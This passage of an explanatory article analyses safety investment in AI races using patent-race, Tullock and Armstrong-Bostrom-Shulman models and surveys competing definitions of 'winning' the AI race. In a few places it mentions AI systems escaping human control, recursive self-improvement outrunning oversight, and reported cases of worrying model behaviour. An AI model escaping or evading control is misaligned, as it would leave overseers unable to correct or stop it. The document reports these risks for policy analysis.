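# Safety investment in technology races when the prize and finish line are ambiguous

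## How economists model races, and where safety enters

A technology race is a competition in which several parties work towards the same advance and the first to reach it gains the most. Firms race for patents, and governments have raced for weapons and for the Moon. If the advance is dangerous, or haste makes it so, each racer must decide how much speed to give up for safety as well as how hard to compete. The simplest models of that decision assume that everybody knows what winning is worth and where the race ends. These assumptions fit poorly with the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies and governments involved do not agree on where it ends or what the prize is.

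Researchers disagree about how an unclear prize and finish line affect safety. Some argue that racers have less reason to cut corners when they cannot tell what winning would bring. Others argue that an unclear finish line makes racers rush, because any month could be decisive. A third view is that the finish line matters little, because a disaster would hit every racer and the fear of it restrains them wherever the line is. These arguments draw on two models that economists devised around 1980 for quite different purposes, neither of which included safety.

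### The patent race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled n identical firms competing to make the same invention. Each firm makes one investment at the start, which sets its chance of success at each moment from then on. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a closely related model in 1980, as did Tom Lee and Louis Wilde.

Economists express the chance of discovery as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A laboratory with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year has roughly a one in ten chance of making the discovery in any year it is still looking, and it waits ten years on average. The same measure works for disasters. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which is a probability of about 11 percent over a year.

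Write h(x) for the hazard rate that spending x buys. A firm that spends nothing has none, and beyond some point each further unit of money buys less. The firm's expected payoff is

V·h(x) / (r + total hazard) − x

Here V is the prize, r is the interest rate at which the firm marks down money that comes later, and the total hazard is the sum of all the firms' hazard rates, its own included. The x at the end is the firm's spending, which it loses whether it wins or not. The denominator has a simple origin. As time passes, the chance that the race is still open shrinks at the total hazard rate while the present value of the prize shrinks at the rate r, so the two add up. (Loury's own formula, as Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, points out, has V/r where this one has V, which suits a prize that pays V every year.)

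If two firms compete for a prize of 100 at an interest rate of 5 percent, and each has a hazard rate of 0.1, each expects 100 × 0.1 / 0.25, or 40, before costs. If one firm doubles its hazard rate to 0.2, its expectation rises to 57.1 and its rival's falls to 28.6. The firm gains 17.1, but 11.4 of that comes from its rival, so together they gain only 5.7. If doubling costs 10, the firm will still do it, even though the pair will be worse off.

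The rival has the same incentive, so it doubles too. Each firm then expects 44.4 before the extra cost and 34.4 after it, down from 40 at the start. A firm that returned to the slower pace alone would expect only 28.6, so neither does. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no racer gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still leave every racer worse off than if all of them had chosen differently, as it does here.

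In general, a firm's private gain from a little more speed is (r + rivals' hazard)/r times the gain to all the firms together, where r is the interest rate. In the example that ratio is 3. The firms as a group gain from speed only because the prize comes sooner, which matters little if the interest rate is low. At an interest rate of zero, extra speed would only move the prize from one firm to another. Each firm ignores the loss it imposes on its rivals, so the industry spends more than is best for its members as a group.

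Loury also found that free entry is wasteful, because firms keep joining the race until no expected profit is left, and by then there are too many. *On the direction of innovation* traces this excess to the same cause, which is that part of what an entrant earns comes out of what the other firms could expect to earn. In Loury's equilibrium, each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but the first discovery still comes sooner because more firms are searching. The result about spending depends on how firms pay for their research. Lee and Wilde had firms pay as they go, for as long as the race lasts, and found that each firm spends more when it has more rivals.

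Loury's result does not cover whether the extra speed also harms society. An invention may be worth far more to the public than to the firm that patents it, so some of the extra speed may be welcome. But private and public valuations still differ. According to *Distributional Competition* (2026), a firm values the whole patent, whereas a planner would value only the time saved compared with when rival firms would have made the invention anyway.

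These early models are also limited because no firm can build up a lead. The economist Reinganum described them as static, since each firm chooses its investment once and never revises it. They also assume a constant hazard rate, so, as Doraszelski (2003) explains, the knowledge a firm has built up makes no difference to its present efforts. A firm ten years into the search is no more likely to finish next year than a newcomer with the same hazard rate. That may be a fair description of searching for a molecule that happens to work, but it is a poor description of a field in which each system helps to build the next.

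### The Tullock contest

The second model leaves out time. The economist Gordon Tullock developed it with lobbying in mind, where several parties spend money to win one government favour. In the simplest version, a racer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in a lottery where spending buys tickets. A formula that converts the racers' efforts or progress into each one's chance of winning is called a contest success function.

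Suppose a racer spends x and all the others together spend y. Its expected payoff is V·x/(x + y) − x. One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so it goes on spending until V·y/(x + y)² has fallen to 1, the price of that unit. If all n racers are alike, then y is (n − 1)x and x + y is nx. Putting these in gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and therefore

x = (n − 1)V / n²

With a prize of 100, two racers spend 25 each, and neither can gain by changing its spending alone. Against a rival who spends 25, a racer's expected profit is 25 if it spends 25, 24.4 if it spends 20, and 24.5 if it spends 30. Five racers spend less each (16) but more in total (80), and each has an expected profit of only 4. Total spending is always (n − 1)/n of the prize, where n is the number of racers, so a large enough field spends nearly the whole prize.

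That figure assumes that everyone spends at once, without seeing what the others do. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) analyzes races in which racers move in turn and see what those before them spent. For a prize of 100, three racers moving in turn spend 78.9 in total, more than the 75 spent by four moving at once. Early movers spend extra to discourage later ones, who cut back by less than that extra amount. Jensen proves that total effort also rises when a rival comes to value the prize more or a new racer joins. A racer facing this added competition spends more only if it was at least as likely to win as everyone else combined, and otherwise spends less.

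Tullock's formula has one more parameter, which appears in nearly every model of an AI race. This is the contest's decisiveness, m, which sets how sharply a small lead in spending raises the chance of winning. A racer that spends x wins with probability x^m divided by the sum of everyone's x^m. If it spends 60 against a rival's 40, it wins 60 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 3 and 98 percent when m is 10. When m is close to zero, all racers have a nearly equal chance whatever they spend. Each racer's equilibrium spending becomes m(n − 1)V/n², so a more decisive contest draws more spending for the same prize, until expected profit falls to zero. With two racers this happens at m = 2, when each spends 50 for an even chance at 100.

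### When the two models are the same

Loury's patent race becomes a Tullock contest, which has no dates or interest rate, if r is zero and the hazard rate is proportional to spending. Each firm's payoff is then V times its share of total spending, minus its own spending. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) established links of this kind between patent races, research tournaments and lobbying contests. *Strategically Equivalent Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2012) describes equivalence in Baye and Hoppe's sense as meaning that the games have the same expected payoff functions, and so the same equilibrium payoffs. Hinnosaar gives the same conditions for the patent race, with a hazard rate linear in spending and firms so patient that the interest rate hardly matters.

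A difference appears when firms are less patient. Jensen illustrates it by treating the interest rate, r, as one more contestant, which spends nothing and wins with probability r/(r + total hazard). In the example above, where the two firms each have a hazard rate of 0.1 and the interest rate is 0.05, the interest rate wins with probability 20 percent and each firm with probability 40 percent. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) models another race that may have no winner, because a discovery made after a deadline earns nothing.

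The equivalence lets economists apply results about lobbying to research races and vice versa, but only within limits. Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, describe Baye and Hoppe's result as holding for certain types of these games, and they show for a related family that two contests with matching strategic behaviour can still call for opposite ways of dividing the prize. Chowdhury and Sheremeta use a looser definition of equivalence, which requires only the same best responses, and compare a contest in which the loser goes bankrupt and pays nothing with one in which the loser bears the cost of both sides' spending. Two racers each spend a third of the prize in both contests, but each racer's expected payoff is a third of the prize in the first and zero in the second. The first contest also shows why borrowed money is a concern, because racers who can walk away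 from their losses each spend a third of the prize, compared with a quarter in Tullock's contest.

### Safety as a second use of effort

In both models a racer makes only one decision. Models of AI races add a second, which is how to split effort between speed and safety. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so any share that goes to safety is unavailable for the other two.

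Let s be the safety level, from 0 for no care to 1 for full care. Taking more care lowers the chance of winning, p(s), and raises the chance that a win goes well, g(s). If losing is worth nothing and neither is a win that ends in disaster, the racer wants p(s)·g(s)·V to be as large as possible. It should add care until the proportional loss in one chance equals the proportional gain in the other:

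g′/g = −p′/p

where the dash marks the change from a small increase in s. A precaution that cuts a racer's chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent is worth taking if it lifts the chance of a good outcome from 80 to anything above 89 percent.

V has dropped out of that condition. If losing is as bad as disaster, a racer balances its two chances in the same way whether the prize is a million or a trillion. The prize comes back in once a racer would rather see a rival win safely than see a disaster. Call what it gets in that case W, so that its own safe win is worth W + V, and suppose that all the racers are equally careful. The condition becomes

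g′/g = (−p′/p) · V/(W + V)

The last fraction measures enmity, which is how much worse a rival's safe win is for a racer than its own, on a scale where 1 makes the rival's win as bad as disaster. At 1, the earlier rule applies again. At 0.5, a racer will give up a tenth of its chance of winning for a gain of a twentieth in the chance that things go well. At zero, it has no reason to cut safety to improve its chance of winning. In this model, a prize erodes safety when it is large relative to what a racer would have anyway, and its absolute size matters much less than people tend to assume.

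This bare version assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, which is questionable. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's potential gains, but each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. Gan calls the share that falls on the others the hazard externality. It has the same structure as Loury's overinvestment, in which a patent racer ignores the profit it takes from its rivals, but an AI laboratory also ignores part of the risk it imposes on them.

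A racer's pace can also affect safety, even if its safety spending stays the same. Gan separates the danger of using a capable system, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each step in capability. Going slower gives safety research more time before each step but also means more months of exposure at every level. Slowing down therefore helps only if researchers learn enough in the extra time, and models that treat speed and danger as one quantity assume that they do.

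### Four things that can be unclear

When people say that nobody knows what winning the AI race means, they may have different things in mind, and economists model them differently.

Racers may be unsure of the size of the prize, V. V is what a racer gains by winning beyond what it gets if a rival wins safely, so a racer can be unsure of it even when it knows what its own invention would earn. In the plain Tullock contest, this uncertainty changes little. Suppose two racers care only about their average gain and know that V is equally likely to be 50 or 150. Each will spend 25, the same as if V were certain to be 100.

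Racers spend less when the loser also gets part of the prize. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 40, because knowledge leaks or customers want a second supplier. Two racers are then competing for only the difference of 60, and each spends 15 instead of the 25 they would spend if the loser got nothing. If they split the gains evenly regardless of who finishes first, they have no reason to race, however large the gains. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) applies this idea to racers who choose when to stop while the hazard of disaster grows. In its model, the lower and upper thresholds for stopping coincide under an even split. The upper threshold moves later as the division of the prize depends more on who holds out longer.

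A third source of doubt is the location of the finish line, meaning the achievement, if there is one, that ends the race or secures the prize. Loury's firms do not know when the discovery will come, but they will all recognise it when it does. In other races, firms may not know which achievement counts, or whether any does. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) partly addresses this problem with a two-stage race whose first stage may be impossible. The longer firms go without a success or an announcement from their rival, the less likely they think it is that the stage can be solved. Suppose two firms start out believing there is a 50 percent chance that it is solvable, and each would succeed at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year if it is. After two years without an announcement, they would put that chance at about 12 percent. (This assumes that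 a firm would announce a success at once; in the model firms do so only early on, and later keep quiet in the hope that the rival gives up.) Eventually a firm that has found nothing quits. When the stage is probably solvable but research is expensive, the fear of being behind makes both firms quit too early, and a single firm working alone would be more likely to complete the project.

Last, racers may not know how large a lead secures the prize. In a Tullock contest, this is uncertainty about m. In a memoryless patent race a lead gives no advantage, but *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) describes a race in which an arbitrarily small lead is enough. In that model, a firm's hazard rate depends on its accumulated experience, and each firm can work at only one intensity. If two firms would both lose money by competing until the discovery, the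 one that started a moment earlier stays in and the other never enters.

Uncertainty about the prize and uncertainty about the finish line can occur separately. In the race to the Moon, everyone knew what the finish line was, but people argued about the value of reaching it. Two companies may agree exactly on what a market is worth but have no idea whether a six-month lead would win it.

The danger line, which none of the four describes, is the level of capability or recklessness beyond which disaster becomes possible or certain. It need not be near the finish line. If it lies beyond the finish, the winner can stop safely but might not. If it comes first, nobody can win without crossing it. Racers may also know where one line is but not the other. A laboratory might have good evidence that systems above some level are unsafe, yet have no idea what achievement would settle the contest. Not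 knowing where the danger starts and not knowing where the race ends could well push its behaviour in opposite directions.

Economists distinguish risk from ambiguity, a distinction that everyday English blurs. A situation involves risk when the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known or agreed, as in a draw from an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black. It involves ambiguity when no agreed or reliable probabilities exist, as when nobody tells the players how many of the balls are red. Nearly all the models above involve risk. Loury's firms know their hazard rates, and Song and Zhao's firms share a starting belief about whether their problem has a solution. *The value of public information in common-value Tullock contests* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2016) studies contests over a prize of uncertain value and also assumes that all the players start from the same probabilities.

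Racers can replace an unknown prize with its average because the model assumes they know the odds. If the prize could be 50 or 150 and the odds are unknown, there is no average to use. Two racers who both plan for 50 spend 12.5 each, and two who both plan for 150 spend 37.5 each. Choosing between these predictions requires an added rule for how people act when they cannot put odds on outcomes. The value of winning an AI race looks much more like a prize with unknown odds than one with known odds. A theorem about prizes with known odds may still be a useful guide to AI races, but applying it requires an argument for why the racers would behave as though they knew the odds.

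## What labs and governments say winning the AI race means

The racers' statements give little sign that they agree on the odds, or even on what they are racing for. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three leading American AI companies, called for slower development. When reporters asked Donald Trump about it, he replied that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His reply leaves unclear what a country would have to do to win, or how anyone would know that it had.

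Scholars have not settled what winning means either. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers for the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The editors let each author define the race and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Several authors describe a competition to reach some AGI-enabled weapon capability, which they do not define. The editors also cite Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, who count five separate races between the United States and China alone.

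When labs and governments talk about winning the AI race, they usually mean one of five things: reaching AGI first, automating AI research first, gaining a lasting military or strategic advantage, taking the largest share of the market, or having the most people build on their systems. A lab or country could easily win in one of these senses and lose in another.

### Artificial general intelligence

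OpenAI set out the best-known finish line in its 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording has stayed the same since at least March 2019, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The definition works well enough as a statement of ambition, but it would be hard to judge whether a system had met it. "Most" could mean most hours, most wages or most occupations. Nursing and bricklaying are economically valuable, so a system that did all the world's office work might still fall short. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. That is a much nearer finish line than the Charter's because it excludes physical work.

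Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as a country of geniuses in a datacenter. A commentary on the essay, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, lists five properties of such a system: it is smarter than top humans in most domains, acts on its own over long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and works much faster than people. This standard is higher than OpenAI's in one respect, because it compares the system with the best humans. The five properties need not arrive together. According to the commentary, tool use was well advanced and AI already worked at high speed in some domains, but the other three properties still faced significant obstacles.

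The RAND editors found that most of their contributors' definitions of AGI describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range, with a degree of autonomy. "A degree of autonomy" is a much weaker requirement than "highly autonomous", so a lab could announce AGI under one definition while a rival, using another, truthfully denied that anyone had achieved it.

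It is also unclear what the runner-up would get. OpenAI's stated mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity. If that happened, a lab might lose very little by finishing second, though the winner could still keep the largest share of the benefits. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, describes AGI as a "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. Rivals would presumably share some of those benefits.

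### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI had to make AGI an event in a contract. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison points out that an agreement like that needs something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

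In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on a more concrete test, described in documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. Microsoft could keep its rights until then. The agreement replaced a test of capability with one of earning potential, so the size of the prize defined the finish line. The test still required judgement, because a system may be able to earn $100 billion years before it has done so, and somebody would have had to forecast those earnings.

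In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Neither company was a credible judge, because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Until the panel verified a declaration, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI could offer developers direct access to its models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first. The 2030 date limited how much either side could lose if the experts could not agree.

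In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed, but two months later they replaced the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive license through 2032, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the clause is gone, and The Decoder, a technology news site, states this outright.

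OpenAI and Microsoft had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. They tried a profit test for AGI, then a panel, and finally settled on fixed dates. This is fairly strong evidence that AGI makes a poor finish line for a contract. It does not prove that nobody could write a workable definition, because the companies were also negotiating other terms in 2026. The same deal let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, which may have mattered more to it than the AGI clause did.

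### AI that does AI research

Some people put the decisive point earlier, when AI can do most of the work of building better AI. The first lab to get there could use each model to build the next one faster, a process usually called recursive self-improvement, and its lead would grow without further effort.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors, and that this is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. If he is right, several labs are gradually crossing this possible finish line at the same time, so no single lab will cross it on a particular day. Amodei also treats the process as more of a danger than a prize, because it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. He thinks labs should pursue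 it very carefully, if at all. The finish line would then be close to the point where AI becomes dangerous, or even the same as it.

Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to pace "automated AI development", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

The second-placed racer's payoff depends on computing power and secrecy. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their systems are equally capable. On these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If two such labs started level and kept up those speeds for a year, the American lab would be ahead by about eleven months of research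 at the Chinese lab's pace, a large lead that would still leave the Chinese lab in the race.

The runner-up might also catch up by copying. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying research secrets, or distilling American models (training a new model on their outputs). Anthropic said in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. If copying is that easy, the runner-up gets most of the capability at a fraction of the cost, and being first is worth much less.

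### Military and strategic advantage

American officials usually talk about winning in terms of China. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China were to "pull away" on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, this puts enmity close to 1, because a Chinese win would be about as bad as a disaster. The two statements also imply different thresholds, since a country with a slightly better model is ahead but has hardly pulled away.

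China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's call for slower development as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this reflects fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy, and that the position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) find that Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical of a slowdown but do not reject it, much like their American counterparts. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown deal that leaves it permanently in second place, which is a weaker condition than having to come first.

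The military account assumes that an AI lead would let one great power impose its will on another. James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that nuclear weapons would prevent this. He thinks AGI would give no state a perfect defence against a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, or a reliable way to destroy them in one strike. Such a strike would be extremely complex and impossible to rehearse in the real world, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from any network. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear peer. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed runner-up would keep its most important protection, and the prize is smaller than Bessent suggests.

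That may not be enough to calm anyone because, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, stability depends on what leaders believe. A government might attack to stop a rival from reaching a decisive capability even if the capability is a fantasy. Racers likewise choose their safety levels according to the prize they think exists.

### What a lead would bring, according to Amodei

Amodei's essay is the most detailed public attempt by the head of a leading lab to say how much speed a racer can give up. He wants companies to slow AI progress so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic would begin by giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei believes even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the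 risk of something going seriously wrong.

But Amodei says the slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). The size of the lead therefore determines how much time American labs can devote to safety. If they take longer, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and run the alignment risks (risks of losing control of the systems) that American companies are preventing. Even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, he writes, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

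These two harms affect a racer's decision differently. If a rival took more care, the danger of it causing an accident would shrink but the danger of domination would remain, so only the second counts as enmity.

Shultz disputes the claim about carelessness. He says Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that American companies are plainly not preventing the problem, since OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States should keep up with China, but objects that Amodei never explains what leading means. He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and phones. For Bauschard, a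 gap matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. It has to hold up outside benchmarks and against the other side's countermeasures, and last beyond the next model release. Drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, which a better model does not provide. He adds that Amodei fears AI may escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that it will remain an obedient tool of governments.

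Under Amodei's rule, the size of the American lead determines how far American labs may slow down, so the permitted slowdown depends on how the lead is defined. Parrack describes the American lead in research as a few months. If that is the right measure, the labs can slow down by only a few months. But Parrack thinks the real advantage is in computing power, where the United States is ahead by about nine to one and by several years. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and puts half of it into research. The United States could match that half unit and still have 8.5 units for everything else, against China's remaining 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. On this measure, American labs could slow down a great deal without falling behind, provided that export controls hold and each lab has enough computing power of its own to keep up if China pools what it has.

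The industry had no agreed definition of "pacing" either when the essay appeared. Leicht asks whether a standard should cover what models can do, how labs allocate their computing power, or how they divide resources between running current models and developing new ones. Amodei had set out his ideas, but Leicht saw little substantive response from the rest of the industry. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which adds proposed principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

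### Market share and adoption

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a more ordinary contest, in which a handful of companies compete for market share and investors' money. Winning means outselling the others, and he thinks Anthropic is ahead by that standard. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, was preparing to go public, and estimated its total potential market at $30 trillion.

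This race has no finish line, because a company that leads this year can lose its customers next year. The runner-up can also do well. Suppose the leading company makes profits of 60 and the second makes 40. The prize is the difference, 20, and enmity is 20 divided by 60, or one third. Under the rule in the previous section, a company would give up a tenth of its chance of winning for an improvement of a thirtieth in the chance that things go well. If the runner-up got nothing, the company would require an improvement of a tenth. In theory, companies are therefore much more willing to give up some chance of winning for safety when the market supports two sellers than when they are fighting for survival.

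Labs depend on investors' money, so a lab that comes second this year may be unable to fund its next model and could later go bankrupt. Karpf thinks the present race, which has few rules to restrain it, is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

A related goal is the widest adoption, which a country can pursue while giving its models away. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the ecosystem that everyone else builds on. Owning the ecosystem means making the open-weight model that others come to rely on, which anyone can download and modify. Leavy thinks China already leads in this second contest. Users downloaded Qwen, a family of Chinese models, three billion times in six months, and developing countries are quickly adopting Chinese systems, which gives China leverage over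 them. He objects that Amodei's plan would hurt the United States on both counts, because inspections, tests before release and an owner who can recall a model make little sense for a model that anyone can copy.

Downloads are easy to count, but their value to the country that supplies the model is much harder to determine. Both governments could also claim victory at once under these two accounts of winning, the United States for having the strongest models and China for having the most widely used ones.

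### Turning a lead into an outcome

Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit. After developing and deploying AI, a country or company must then use it to gain a specific advantage over competitors. It also needs what Lohn calls a theory of victory, a plan for how that advantage will lead to success despite an adversary's efforts to prevent it.

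Lohn examines eight types of competitive advantage, using examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. Superior AI can be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive, depending on how people use it. He expects some decisive advantages, but bottlenecks, adversaries' countermeasures and limits unrelated to AI will reduce their number. A lead in AI may also be too small and brief to produce many of them.

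A decisive advantage may still not secure victory. Lohn sorts theories of victory into six categories, including dominance, denial and cooperation. Under dominance, the stronger competitor forces its will on a weaker one that can do little to resist. Lohn says this has been the main American approach, both among companies and in foreign policy. Denial means stopping adversaries from achieving their goals, as the United States has tried to do with export controls and intellectual property protection. It has no obvious end, because the adversary can keep trying. Cooperation seeks gains for both sides, for instance by spreading the supply chain and the rewards across partners. The same technical lead could therefore leave the runner-up with almost nothing or with a good share of the rewards, depending on which approach the leader chooses.

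A racer that ignores these stages will overestimate the prize. Suppose, for illustration, that the hoped-for outcome is worth 100. If a technical lead has a 60 percent chance of producing a decisive advantage, and that advantage has a 50 percent chance of producing the outcome, the lead is worth 30. Nobody has reliable probabilities for either step, so the value of a lead is ambiguous in the economists' sense.

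The table sets each account of winning against the four things that can be unclear in a race.

| Account of winning | Size of the prize | What second place gets | Finish line | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to AGI | Unknown; one contract put it at about $100 billion in profit | Unclear; a good deal if the benefits spread | Several rival definitions | Unknown |
| First to automate AI research | Unknown | Little if the lead compounds, much if rivals can copy | Gradual, and already under way | Depends on computing power and secrecy |
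| Lasting military advantage | Disputed; smaller if nuclear deterrence holds | Disputed, from subjection to safety behind its own weapons | None named | Enough to defeat countermeasures; size unknown |
| Market share | Measurable in money, though forecasts are uncertain | A profitable business, if it can still raise funds | None | A small lead earns a little more |
| Widest adoption | Influence, which is hard to price | Its own users, and free use of the leader's open models | None | Enough that users would find it costly to switch |

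## The view that unclear winning leaves more room for safety

None of the five accounts of winning has an agreed figure for how large a lead is enough, and most have no definite finish line. Some people find this reassuring, because cutting safety to go faster is worth doing only if the extra speed makes a racer noticeably more likely to win and winning is much better than letting a rival win. If nobody can tell whether being two months ahead will matter, gaining two months is a poor reason to skip a safety test. On this view, anything that weakens the link between a little extra speed and the prize leaves racers more room for safety.

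The mathematics behind this view is fairly strong. It starts from a model in which the link is as tight as it can be.

### When the fastest racer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first true AI, and many later models extend it. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Once a team has won, the other teams' safety levels don't affect the outcome.

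A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is enmity.

The teams' capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Going from no precautions to full precautions always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 5, a team that abandons every precaution gains one point, while capabilities range over five points. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat any fully careful team by taking no precautions.

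In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time. Organisations knew what money and people they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

No team has reason to think it differs from the others, so all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. It will overtake its best rival if it would otherwise have fallen short by less than ε. Its capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, so this happens with probability ε/μ. The team's own win, worth s on average, then replaces a rival's win, worth s(1 − e), which is an improvement of s·e. The expected gain from going faster is therefore ε·s·e/μ.

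Against this, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and those wins have now become more dangerous by ε. That costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when s·e/μ = 1/n, or

s = μ/(e·n)

The teams choose full safety if μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams is at least 1. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams and the same enmity and μ, the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams had an enmity of 0.5 instead, they would choose full safety.

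Each term has a simple explanation. Safety rises with μ because cutting corners wins fewer races when ability matters more. It falls with e because a team that dreads a rival's success gains more by preventing it. It falls with n because a team pays for its own carelessness only if it wins, and in a crowded field it probably won't. (The chance of overtaking the best rival, ε/μ, is the same however many rivals there are.)

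The formula does not include the size of the prize. A disaster destroys the prize, so a bigger prize raises the loss from carelessness as much as the reward for speed. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found the same thing when they added to the model a pledge by AI developers to give away much of any enormous profits. One effect of the pledge is to scale down the winner's and the losers' payoffs by the same factor, and this scaling does not change anyone's behaviour.

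The pledge does narrow the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the winner gives away half its profits, and every firm values a donated dollar 60 percent as much as a dollar it keeps. If enmity starts at 1, the winner's payoff falls from 1 to 0.8 and a loser's rises from 0 to 0.3. Enmity falls to 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63, which raises safety from 0.5 to 0.8 in the two-team example above.

### When the fastest racer can lose

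The highest score always wins in Armstrong's model, even if the margin is a millionth of a point. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this rule for a race between two states. They kept the rest of the set-up but let luck overturn a lead. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

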